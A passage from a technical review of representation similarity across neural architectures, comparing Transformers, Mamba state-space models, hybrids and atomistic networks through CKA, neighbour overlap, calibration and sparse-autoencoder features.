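Networks that predict atomic energies and forces provide a test outside language. Many of them use message passing, in which each atom repeatedly exchanges vectors with its neighbours. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) compared four atomistic networks on crystals using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similar the pairwise inner products of two models' representations are. Two message-passing networks, MACE and CHGNet, scored above 0.8 with each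 other. ORB v2, which Steier describes as Transformer-based, scored below 0.4 with both of them and with a third message-passing network, SevenNet.

The low score is weak evidence about the effect of the Transformer architecture, because the model may not be a Transformer and its training also differed. Neumann, Gin and colleagues (2024), who built the model, describe it in *Orb* as a message-passing network that weights its messages with attention-style gates. They first trained it to remove noise from the positions of atoms.

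Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, provide better evidence for the architecture view. They fitted the best linear map from one model's features to another's and measured the remaining error, where 0 means perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than predicting the average. The error averaged 0.66 between four different models, leaving about 44% of the variance unexplained. Between versions of MACE trained on different data, it averaged 0.31, leaving about 10% unexplained.

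However, the four models also differed in their data and training. Another comparison by Chorna and colleagues shows how much training can matter. Two networks with nearly the same design were trained on the same structures, one to predict energies and forces and the other to predict the electronic density of states. The error between them was 0.68 in one direction and 0.56 in the other, about as large as the errors between different architectures.

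Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*. On materials similar to those in training, models with the same training data resembled each other more than models with the same architecture did. On unfamiliar molecules, the models grouped by architecture. Training could also change how similar a model was to those with other architectures. A newer version of Orb closely matched MACE when it derived forces from its predicted energy and was penalized during training for treating rotated structures inconsistently. A version without these features was much less similar.

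The grouping on unfamiliar inputs makes sense if training data determines a network's behaviour mainly on inputs similar to that data, and architecture determines how the network extrapolates. This could matter a lot for adversarial examples, which are often unusual inputs. But these networks process atoms and have no recurrent memory of a text, so results from them cannot settle the question for Mamba. A network can also learn structure that is not built into its architecture. *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors* (2025) describes a Transformer with no built-in notion of neighbouring atoms that learned from data to limit its attention by distance and to arrange elements much as the periodic table does.

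### Different memories, similar representations

A defender of the data view can accept the copying bound and the retrieval failures and still deny that they show different representations, because a limit on how much a network can retain does not determine how it encodes what it does retain. Mamba cannot represent a phone number it has lost, but when it has retained the number, it may represent it in the same way as a Transformer.

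Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) support this reply in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*. They studied multiple-choice questions, where a model has to link the right answer to its letter. In both Transformers and Mamba-type models, one kind of component condenses each answer option into a single token's vector, and another picks out the relevant option. Disabling one such component in a pruned version of the Transformer Llama-3.1-8B reduced its score from 66% to about 25%, the level of guessing, but left its average on tests of knowledge unchanged at about 39%. The Mamba-type models used the same mechanism but less sharply, which suggests that the retrieval gap comes from a few components rather than the whole network. One of these models was trained to imitate Llama, so its similarity is weaker evidence, but the other, Falcon-Mamba, was not.

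The reply works well for knowledge stored in the weights, which a fixed-size state does not limit, but less well for information from a long context. A token's vector in the residual stream depends on contributions from earlier tokens, and if a recurrent layer has dropped one, later layers cannot restore it. The vectors of a Transformer and a Mamba model should then differ at exactly the tokens whose meaning depends on the lost information.

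The architecture view is therefore most plausible when limited to particular kinds of findings. Findings about attention patterns and long-range recall should transfer poorly to recurrent networks, and attacks that make a recurrent state lose information should have little effect on a Transformer. Findings about word meaning should transfer well, because a word's meaning usually depends on the weights and a few nearby words. Number embeddings in LSTMs are another test of this view.

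A more direct test would compare how a Transformer and a Mamba model represent the same words as the relevant context moves further away. If the view is right, their representations should become less similar as the distance grows. This difference should persist as both models get better at predicting text, unless training greatly improves how Mamba uses its state. Finding that the representations were equally similar at every distance, even where only the Transformer could retrieve the information, would be strong evidence against the view.

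Hybrids should fall between Transformers and pure Mamba models, depending on which layers do the retrieval. Bick and colleagues found that in hybrids trained from scratch, the attention layers came to perform the step that picks out the relevant information. Findings about recall in Transformers should therefore carry over to hybrids better than to pure Mamba models, even if most of a hybrid's layers are recurrent.

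## Whether measured similarity between networks is real

Both views predict how similar two networks' representations are, so the dispute partly depends on how researchers measure similarity. The two most common measures can give opposite results for the same pair of networks. Large networks can also score highly by chance, which is a serious problem for the Platonic representation hypothesis because more capable networks are usually larger.

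### What CKA and mKNN measure

Suppose two networks process the same $n$ inputs. The rows of a matrix $X$ are the first network's vectors, the rows of $Y$ are the second network's, and each network's average vector has been subtracted. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F} = \frac{\langle XX^\top,\, YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}$$

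where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The version on the right is easier to interpret. $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ are the two networks' kernels, written as tables. CKA treats each table as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A score of 1 means that the tables are proportional.

Like the kernels, CKA stays the same under rotation. It also stays the same when the whole representation is rescaled, but stretching a single axis changes it. Because large entries dominate the sum, CKA depends mostly on the few directions along which the inputs vary most, and differences between similar inputs barely affect it. When Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models on photographs with long captions, three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA.

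The neighbour overlap that Huh and colleagues used, mKNN, is

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

where $N_X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in the first network, and $N_Y(i)$ the same for the second. The score doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are, how they rank among themselves, or where all the other inputs lie.

A network might place 1,000 pictures in 20 tight, well-separated groups of 50. If a second network moves the groups but keeps them apart, without rearranging the pictures inside them, every picture has the same ten neighbours and mKNN stays at 1, while CKA can fall a long way. If the second network keeps the groups in place but rearranges the pictures at random within each one, CKA hardly changes, but each picture's ten neighbours become a random ten of the other 49, so mKNN falls to 10/49, or about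 0.20. Only a perfect CKA guarantees a perfect mKNN. The two networks' tables are then proportional, so their distances are the same up to scale and every picture has the same neighbours.

### Similarity by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA is well above zero even for unrelated representations, and that it rises with network size.

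One cause is width, the number of dimensions $d$ in each vector. Each entry of $X^\top Y/(n-1)$ is the covariance between one dimension of the first network and one of the second. If the networks are unrelated, the true covariance is zero, but a finite sample gives a small positive or negative number. For dimensions with variance 1, its expected square is $1/(n-1)$. CKA adds up these squares, so they can't cancel, and there are $d_x d_y$ of them:

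$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\frac{X^\top Y}{n-1}\right\|_F^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

After CKA's normalisation, the chance score for two networks of width $d$ compared on $n$ inputs grows roughly as $d/n$ when this ratio is small. If the dimensions are independent and vary equally, the chance score is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for a width of 1,024 and 0.8 for a width of 4,096.

Real networks have lower chance CKA scores because their dimensions are correlated. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact average chance CKA over all random pairings of the inputs as $\sqrt{r_X r_Y}/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $r_X$ and $r_Y$ are the two networks' effective dimensions. The effective dimension is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and increases as the variation spreads out. Two networks with an effective dimension of 50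 would have a chance CKA of about 0.05 on 1,024 inputs, whatever their width.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that variation is spread more evenly in Mamba-type models than in Transformers. Two unrelated Mamba models would therefore have a higher CKA by chance than two unrelated Transformers of the same width, so raw scores for Mamba pairs and Transformer pairs are not comparable.

Width also inflates the measured similarity of representations that really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove this for two representations that each consist of a shared signal plus independent noise. If the number of inputs is fixed and the width grows, the measured CKA approaches 1 even if the true value is, say, 0.25.

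For mKNN the chance score is $k/(n-1)$, because each of an input's $k$ neighbours in one network has that probability of being a neighbour in the other. This score doesn't depend on network width, and researchers choose $k$ and $n$.

The other cause is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers often compare all pairs of layers and report the best score, as Huh and colleagues did. The best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. If the networks have $L_A$ and $L_B$ layers, the expected best chance score is at most

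$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log(L_A L_B)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average chance score, $\sigma$ describes how much the scores vary, and $C$ is a constant. Going from two 12-layer networks (144 pairs) to a 24-layer and a 32-layer network (768 pairs) raises the second term by about 16%. This effect is smaller than that of width, but the two add up because large networks tend to be both wide and deep.

### Calibration by shuffling

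Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by measuring how high the score gets when there is no relationship. For example, with 1,024 captioned pictures, a vision model, a language model and $k = 10$, the procedure first computes mKNN for every pair of layers and keeps the best score. That score might be 0.16, about the highest that Huh and colleagues found.

The next step is to shuffle the captions, so that picture 1 might go with caption 637, and to compute the best score again. Every layer gets the same shuffle. The distances within each model stay as they were, and only the correspondence between the models is lost. After 500 shuffles there are 501 scores, including the real one. Sorted from lowest to highest, the 476th is the threshold $\tau$, which a score should exceed only about 5% of the time if the models are unrelated. The calibrated score is

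$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right)$$

so anything at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score remains 1.

In this example, chance mKNN is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098, which means a picture and its caption share about one neighbour for every ten pictures. For a single pair of layers, the shuffled scores should vary by about 0.001 around chance, if we treat the pictures as independent. Choosing the best pair of layers raises them slightly, so suppose that $\tau$ is 0.012. The calibrated score is then (0.16 − 0.012)/(1 − 0.012), or about 0.15, close to the raw score of 0.16. Calibration can change CKA much more. For example, a raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17.

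Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of models (12 language models and 17 vision models) on the 1,024 captioned pictures that Huh and colleagues had used. They checked how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's capability. For CKA, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For mKNN, it was 0.85 before and 0.84 after. With 100 neighbours instead of ten, the mKNN correlation was 0.79 both before and after. Other global measures behaved like CKA. A video model gave the same pattern as the image models.

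After calibration, all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure, so global similarity itself remained. The evidence that global similarity grows with capability largely disappeared, though a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible.

### The Aristotelian representation hypothesis

From these results, Gröger and colleagues proposed a narrower hypothesis, named after Plato's student Aristotle. It holds that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. The Platonic hypothesis implies this one, because networks with the same distances must also have the same neighbours, but this one does not imply the Platonic hypothesis.

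The trend survived calibration for three different neighbour-based measures and across all five families of vision models, which strengthens the case that the similarity is real. Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that counts only inputs that are close together, and found no alignment after calibration. The models therefore seemed to be similar in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how close those neighbours were.

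There is also a plausible reason why networks might share neighbours but not distances. Shi and colleagues analyse an idealised world similar to the one in Huh and colleagues' derivation. Two learners see the same data but minimise different contrastive objectives. With enough data, if one learner puts two inputs at a squared distance $D$, the other puts them at

$$2\left(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

where $t$ is a constant called the temperature. With $t = 0.5$, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73. The farther input is still farther, so every neighbour stays the same, but the ratio between the distances shrinks from 2 to 1.37. CKA would be below 1 even with unlimited data.

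But this explanation does not seem to fit real networks well. Shi and colleagues trained small image networks with the two objectives, and all 64 pairs disagreed even about neighbours. They also tested whether the distances in existing vision and language models differ only by such an order-preserving curve. Allowing any such curve, instead of a straight line, explained at most about 0.1% more of the difference in a typical pair, so the models do order many distances differently.

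If the Aristotelian hypothesis is right, less should transfer between architectures than the Platonic hypothesis suggests. A search for similar documents could give much the same results in two networks, but a direction that controls behaviour in one might have no counterpart in the other, because two spaces can share neighbours without being related by a linear map.

### Larger collections of pictures

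Koepke and colleagues object that ten neighbours out of 1,024 are not really local. Ten is about 1% of the collection, so some of them may share little with the input beyond a broad category. In a larger collection, both models have closer neighbours, but not necessarily the same ones. For a photograph of a car, the nearest neighbours in a vision model may be cars in the same pose, while those in a language model may be captions about the same make of car.

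They tested this by searching for neighbours in larger collections. Between a vision model and a language model, mKNN with ten neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. With one neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. When the number of neighbours, $k$, was always 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable.

The original score requires little agreement between the models. Suppose the 1,024 items fall into categories of about 75, and the two models share these categories but arrange the items within each one independently. Each of an item's ten neighbours in one model then has a 10 in 74 chance of being among its ten neighbours in the other, which gives an expected mKNN of about 0.135. If $k$ is always 1% of the collection, the score stays at about 0.14 whatever the collection's size, as Koepke and colleagues also found.

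However, agreement on categories does not fully explain the measured similarity. With 15 million items, each category would have about 1.1 million members, so networks that agreed only on categories would have an mKNN of about 0.00001 with ten neighbours. The measured value is far higher, at 0.008. Much of the excess probably comes from near-identical pictures, which Koepke and colleagues say account for most of the remaining matches.

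Shi and colleagues measured this more precisely, on collections of 256 to 16,384 photographs. If the models shared only categories, each doubling of the collection would halve the score. For vision and language models, each doubling reduced it by about a third. The models therefore agree to some extent on distinctions finer than broad categories, but the agreement weakens steadily as the comparison becomes finer. Shi and colleagues add that a fall at fixed $k$ is at least partly due to a change in what the test measures, because a photograph's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection.

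The objection is also weaker for two models trained on the same kind of data. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, each doubling reduced the score by about 14% for pairs of vision models, but by under 1% for Pythia Transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. Koepke and colleagues found that models of the same modality stayed much more alike in large collections. On long captions, six language models from different families ordered the distances between similar items almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

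A comparison between Mamba and a Transformer is of this kind, because both models read text. The collapse in similarity between pictures and captions is therefore weak evidence that similarity between Mamba and a Transformer would also collapse. A good test would repeat the measurement on larger and larger collections of text and check whether the similarity between Mamba and a Transformer persists as well as the similarity between two Pythia models.

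Koepke and colleagues also question whether alignment rises with capability. Among a million items, better language models no longer matched the vision model more closely at $k = 10$, although they did when $k$ was 1% of the collection. Even on the original 1,024 items, recent language models did not follow the line fitted to older ones. When capability was measured by four tests of reasoning and knowledge, that line predicted their alignment worse than guessing the average would have. The trend partly continued when capability was measured by a test of common sense or by text prediction. This looks more like a plateau than steady progress towards a single representation, at least with the vision model held fixed.

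### Spanning trees and distances

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, criticise the Aristotelian hypothesis for relying on a comparison between CKA and mKNN, which differ in two ways. CKA is global and uses numerical values, while mKNN is local and uses only the identity of the neighbours. When the trend in one measure disappears and the trend in the other survives, we can't tell which difference is responsible.

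To separate them, You and colleagues used a global measure that ignores exact distances. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all $n$ inputs. Each tree has $n-1$ links, and the score is the share that two models' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs of models, this overlap was significantly above chance for every pair and generally grew with model size, even after calibration. You and colleagues conclude that models also converge on global structure, provided the measure ignores exact distances.

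They then added distances back in. Each shared link or neighbour counted with the weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the two models' normalised distances and $\tau$ (here not a threshold) sets how strict the comparison is. If the two distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at $\tau = 1$, 0.39 at $\tau = 0.1$ and nearly zero at $\tau = 0.01$. The actual scores fell to about 84%, 37% and 6% of their original values, and the drop was nearly the same for neighbours and for trees.

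A stricter test inevitably lowers scores, so the fact that their growth with model size also flattened is better evidence. On this account, the Aristotelian hypothesis is right that distances do not converge but wrong to limit convergence to local neighbourhoods.

However, the evidence for global convergence is weaker than it looks, because a minimum spanning tree consists mostly of local links. It always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. If that link were missing, adding it and removing a longer link at the same input would shorten the tree. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. This probably explains why tree overlap and mKNN had a correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

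The remaining links connect separate clusters, so they are the ones that test global structure. In at least 93% of pairs, models shared more of these links than chance would predict, which suggests that they have some global structure in common. Shi and colleagues could not establish that the overlap grows with model size, so convergence of that structure remains unproven.

### Whether calibration hid a global trend

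Shi and colleagues argue that much of this dispute comes from comparing tests of different strength. They call one test stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. The strongest test is agreement on all distances, followed by agreement up to a common scale, which a perfect CKA requires, and then agreement on the order of all distances. Agreement on neighbours and agreement on spanning trees are weaker still, and neither implies the other. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis is about agreement on all distances, but their main evidence comes from one of the weakest tests.

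Some of the conflicting results are compatible, because a pair of models can pass a weak test and fail a strong one. But Shi and colleagues also question whether the trend between CKA and capability disappears after calibration. Calibration subtracts a threshold that depends on the highest chance score among all pairs of layers. The layers with the highest chance score are those with the largest effective dimension, which are not necessarily the layers that match best.

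Suppose two models match best at a pair of middle layers, with a CKA of 0.50 and a chance score of 0.10. Calibrating that pair alone, with 0.10 as the threshold, gives 0.44. If another pair of layers has a chance score of 0.45, calibrating the maximum over all pairs raises the threshold to roughly 0.45 and gives only 0.09. A larger model with one layer of very high effective dimension could therefore get a lower calibrated score than a smaller model, even if its best layers match better.

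Something like this happened in three of the four families of language models that Shi and colleagues studied. They measured the rank correlation between model size and CKA with vision models, before and after calibrating the maximum:

| Language models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In Pythia, the raw score grew faster than the threshold, so the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated CKA at a fixed middle or final layer, the trend kept its direction in all four families. This suggests that the calibrated maximum is a good test of whether two models are related at all, but a poor way to compare how closely different pairs are related.

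It does not show that global convergence is real. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. The results also depended on a routine preprocessing choice, even for the measure that had seemed most robust to calibration. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme values before scaling every vector to the same length. Without the clipping, the trends at the middle layer of BLOOMZ reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mKNN.

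One result from Gröger and colleagues is also hard to explain by chance similarity. They tested an unbiased version of CKA, designed to average about zero for unrelated models, yet its correlation with capability fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. Shi and colleagues calculate that with 1,024 inputs, shuffled scores of this version typically lie within about 0.0014 of zero at a given pair of layers, so calibration has very little to subtract. In their own experiments, calibration changed this version's trend by at most 0.06. Shi and colleagues measured trends within model families, while Gröger and colleagues measured them across all models, but it isn't obvious that this accounts for the difference. It seems best to treat global convergence as an open question, as Shi and colleagues do.

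### Untrained networks

Shuffling shows whether two networks are related, but not whether training made them so. Two networks given the same prompts could have similar representations even before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) measured this in 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, using each model's vector at the last token of the prompt. The average CKA between models was 0.864 with random weights and only 0.612 with trained weights.

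Usama and Chang did not calibrate these scores by shuffling, and with only 800 inputs, chance may account for part of them. But neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). With five neighbours and 800 inputs, chance would give an overlap of about 0.006, so it can't explain either number.

A study of 14 language models concludes that much of their similarity comes from their shared architecture, and that training drives them apart. The results show that a high raw similarity score is not by itself evidence of learned convergence. They do not show that architecture is the cause, because all 14 models were Transformers and were given the same problems. The shared problems could also produce similarity, since even a random network may give similar vectors to two prompts that share many words. This could also be true of an untrained Mamba model,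 which is not a Transformer.

A small experiment by Gröger and colleagues fits the idea that the inputs matter. They fed the same random noise to pairs of unrelated random networks, and calibrated CKA was zero. Unlike real prompts, noise has no groups of similar inputs for a network to preserve. But these networks were also much simpler than Transformers, so architecture could explain part of the difference.

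The result does not refute the Platonic hypothesis either. That hypothesis is about trained networks of different capability, and networks could start out alike for trivial reasons, move apart early in training, and later converge on something more meaningful. Another of Usama and Chang's findings is a better objection. Trained models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (a CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). If similarity came from an accurate picture of the world, models should be more alike on the problems they get right. Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

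Similarity also depended heavily on the layer. Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer where a linear probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Reporting only the best pair of layers would hide this difference.

One could compare an untrained Transformer with an untrained Mamba model on the same text to find out how much architecture contributes to similarity. If they were about as similar as two untrained Transformers, the similarity would have to come mostly from the inputs. If they were much less similar, shared architecture would better explain the similarity between the untrained Transformers, and probably some of the similarity between trained ones. The same baseline is needed to show that training has made Mamba and a Transformer alike, because the trained pair should be more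 similar than the untrained pair, or similar in some way that untrained networks are not.

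## How far Transformers and state-space models share geometry and features

Pythia, a Transformer, and Mamba, a state-space model, are the most useful pair for comparing the two architectures. Both were trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, and use the same tokenizer, so researchers can compare their vectors token by token. The overall shapes of their representation spaces differ a lot, but the neighbourhoods of single tokens and many individual features are very similar.

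### The overall shape of the space

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compared two Transformers (Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B), two state-space models (Mamba-1.4B and FalconMamba-7B) and a hybrid (Jamba2-3B) on about 500,000 token vectors from educational web text. For each layer they measured the share of the variance that lies along the single strongest direction. They also used IsoScore, which is 1 when the variance spreads equally over all dimensions, and effective rank, which counts how many directions the vectors use:

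$$\exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The singular values $\sigma_k$ measure how far the set of vectors extends along each independent direction. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four makes up 97% of their sum and the others 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found a dominant direction in Pythia and Falcon, but not in the state-space models. This direction also appeared in Llama 3 and Qwen2, and its share of the variance changed little with model size. The state-space models had a higher effective rank than Transformers of the same size in all but the final layers.

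The hybrid model, Jamba2, is the best evidence that attention causes the difference, because all of its layers were trained on the same data. At each attention layer, effective rank fell and the strongest direction's share rose, and the Mamba layers that followed gradually reversed both changes. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also write that IsoScore rose at the attention layers, which would mean a more even spread. This contradicts their summary and the other two measures, so it is probably an error, and the argument about attention is better based on those two measures alone.

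### Capacity and stored facts

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested whether a space with one dominant direction holds less information. They trained small autoencoders to compress a layer's vector to $r$ numbers and then reconstruct it. They then replaced one token's vector with its reconstruction and measured how much the model's prediction changed. At equal $r$, the change was similar in Pythia and Mamba, except in Mamba's last layer, which was much more sensitive.

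With that layer excluded, the damage to the two models correlated across layers at 0.86 for $r = 64$ and 0.91 for $r = 512$. A stricter coefficient, which also requires the amount of damage to match, gave 0.64 and 0.83. The two models are therefore sensitive at similar layers, but under a tight bottleneck the amounts of damage differ more than one would expect from the phrase "tightly matched."

The dominant direction also seems to matter little for probing facts. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz removed the strongest directions and retrained their linear probes for facts, accuracy fell by similar amounts in both architectures. It also fell by similar amounts when they kept only the strongest directions. Linear probes should therefore work despite Mamba's different geometry. Methods that rely on raw distances or angles may not, since a dominant direction can strongly affect both.

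### Local similarity

CKA between Pythia and Mamba, averaged over layers, was also higher for sentences about one kind of fact (0.78) than for general text (0.52). The gap remained when Ben-Artzy and Schwartz repeated the test after whitening, which rescales each space to have equal variance in every direction so that the strongest directions do not dominate the score.

This gap may be partly due to which vectors Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compared. They used the vector at the last token of the fact's object, such as "Europe" in a sentence about a continent. Many sentences about continents have the same object, so both models could group those sentences simply because they share a word. The CKA expected by chance also rises when there are fewer inputs or a higher effective dimension. Whitening increases the effective dimension, so the whitened scores in particular need a shuffled baseline, which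 they do not report.

The neighbour overlap (mKNN) is better evidence for local similarity. Among 10,000 tokens of general text, each token had largely the same ten nearest neighbours in Pythia and Mamba when the layers compared were at the same relative depth. The same was true of Falcon and FalconMamba. The overlap expected by chance is 0.001. But the shared tokenizer may contribute too, because the nearest neighbours of one "bank" are often other occurrences of "bank". A stricter test would compare only occurrences of the same word and check whether both models separate river banks from financial ones.

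After 5,000 training steps, about 4% of the total, Pythia was already as similar to the finished Mamba as it was to its own final version. The share of the strongest direction did not settle until about 25% of the way through training, and effective rank rose and then fell. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, also found that effective rank moves up and down during training in both Pythia and OLMo, another family of Transformers.

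Pythia's neighbourhoods came to match Mamba's early in training, and Pythia kept improving long afterwards. This fits poorly with the Platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts that networks become more alike as they become more capable. Most of the local similarity may therefore reflect simple regularities that any language model learns quickly, such as which words occur in similar contexts. However, the test followed only Pythia, because no intermediate versions of the Mamba model were available.

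### How representations change with depth

Mamba is not typical of all recurrent models. Hoang, Do and colleagues measured effective rank in every layer of six Transformers, nine recurrent models and six hybrids (*Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, 2025, revised in 2026). They used 2,000-token inputs from seven datasets and divided each effective rank by the maximum possible. On average, the Transformers had 87% of their peak effective rank at the output, the recurrent models 55%, and the hybrids 56%.

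Individual models differed widely from these averages. Mamba and Mamba-2 retained only 30% to 36%, but DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet retained more than 92%, above the Transformer average, so a recurrent memory does not always lead to this loss. Attention does not always prevent it either, since the lowest value, 15%, came from Falcon-H1, a hybrid with attention in every block.

Hoang and colleagues also conclude that recurrent models reach a higher peak, averaging 0.493 against 0.476 for Transformers. This difference is too small to mean much, and two GPT-Neo models from 2021 with low peaks pull the Transformer average down. The other four Transformers average about 0.54.

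The models also differ in how smoothly a token's vector changes from layer to layer. Hoang and colleagues measured how far each layer's vector lies from the midpoint between its neighbours, relative to the total variation across layers, so a lower score means a smoother change. Deeper models score lower, so it is best to compare models of equal depth. Among 24-layer models, the recurrent models scored 0.24 to 0.26 and the Transformers 0.29 to 0.32. Two hybrids scored below 0.20, so hybrids do not always fall between the two.

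To find out how much of the rank profile comes from training, Hoang and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones. This reversed the order, and the recurrent models' effective rank at the output now averaged three to nine times that of the Transformers, depending on how the researchers drew the weights. In one version, Pythia-1.4B's effective rank was 0.21 with random weights and 0.44 with trained ones, while Mamba-1.4B's was 0.63 with random weights and 0.20 with trained ones.

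Training on the same text moved the two models in opposite directions. If architecture alone fixed the geometry, their untrained order should have persisted, and if data alone did, they should have ended up with similar values. Some of the gap between the untrained models may come from the procedure, which randomised the recurrent models' token embeddings but not the Transformers' in two of its three versions. But the gap was also large in the version that kept all embeddings.

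### Where the answer is

Hoang and colleagues also tested whether the vector of a prompt's last token contains the position of the answer. In one task, the prompt listed 35 random keys with their values and asked for the value of one key. A linear probe was used to predict which of 11 positions the right pair occupied, so chance accuracy was 9%. In the other task, the prompt contained 13 documents, and the one with the answer could be in any of seven positions, so chance accuracy was 14%.

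When the answer was near the end, the probes did well on all three groups of models. When it was in the middle of the key-value list, average accuracy was 88% for Transformers, 98% for hybrids and 41% for recurrent models. With documents, the figures were 52%, 43% and 15%, so the recurrent models were close to chance. This fits the architecture view's prediction that representations should differ where they depend on retrieval from the context. The gap was largest in the middle of the prompt, not at its start, so simple fading with distance is not the whole explanation.

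Four of the models learned from the Pile with the same tokenizer and have similar sizes. Mamba2Attn is a version of Mamba-2 with attention in six of its 64 layers. The probe results here are for the key-value task:

| Model | Peak effective rank | Share retained at output | Probe accuracy, best layer | Probe accuracy, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.525 | 91% | 99.8% | 85.9% |
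| Mamba-2.8B | 0.606 | 30% | 70.7% | 47.1% |
| Mamba2-2.7B | 0.488 | 36% | 79.8% | 55.1% |
| Mamba2Attn-2.7B | 0.536 | 29% | 99.9% | 90.8% |

The hybrid resembles Mamba in its geometry and Pythia in the information a probe can read from it. Six attention layers were enough to let a probe read the answer's position, but they did not prevent the loss of effective rank. Similar geometry is therefore poor evidence of similar content, and a finding about a Transformer's geometry could fail to hold in a hybrid even if a finding about its recall carries over.

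Attention can also affect one measure of geometry without affecting another. In two other hybrids, Zamba2 and Qwen3.5, Hoang and colleagues found that the layers with attention did not reduce ordinary effective rank more than the purely recurrent layers did. They did cause a larger drop in a version of effective rank that gives more weight to strong directions. This fits the growth of the strongest direction in Jamba2, but suggests that the fall in its ordinary effective rank may not be general.

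### Matching individual features

Two spaces with different overall shapes can still contain the same features. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, looked for matching features in Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the residual stream after every layer of both models, each with 24,576 features, and recorded when the features were active on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature $i$, the score is its highest correlation with any Mamba feature in any layer:

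$$\rho_i = \max_j \,\mathrm{corr}(v_i, u_j)$$

where $v_i$ lists the activations of Pythia's feature $i$ on all the tokens, and $u_j$ those of Mamba's feature $j$.

The highest of many correlations is positive even for unrelated features. Wang and colleagues therefore compared Pythia's features with random ones of equal sparsity, and found that an average above 0.196 would be very unlikely by chance. They also needed to know how high the score could realistically be. For this they matched Pythia with a second Pythia from a separate training run, and with itself after training new SAEs. They repeated all three comparisons on models with 2.8 billion parameters:

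| Pythia compared with | Small models | 2.8B models |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.681 | 0.792 |
| Another Pythia | 0.725 | 0.847 |
| Itself, with new SAEs | 0.806 | 0.878 |

In the small models, changing the training run lowered the average score by 0.081, and changing the architecture as well lowered it by another 0.044. More than 60% of Pythia's features had almost the same score with Mamba as with the second Pythia. The extra drop from changing the architecture stayed between 0.02 and 0.06 when Wang and colleagues varied the text, the type of SAE, its sparsity and its size. This is good evidence that most features SAEs find in a small Transformer have close counterparts in Mamba.

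However, this comparison slightly favors Mamba because Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12. Each Pythia feature therefore had about 590,000 possible partners in Mamba but only 295,000 in the second Pythia. Having more candidates can only raise the best correlation, so changing the architecture may lower the correlation by somewhat more than 0.044.

The larger models had higher scores, both between two Pythia models and with Mamba, which is consistent with the Platonic hypothesis. But the gap between these two sets of scores grew from 0.044 to 0.055, while the drop in score from changing only the Pythia model shrank from 0.081 to 0.031. If differences between architectures were noise that fades as models improve, both numbers should shrink. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but on this evidence the two architectures are not converging.

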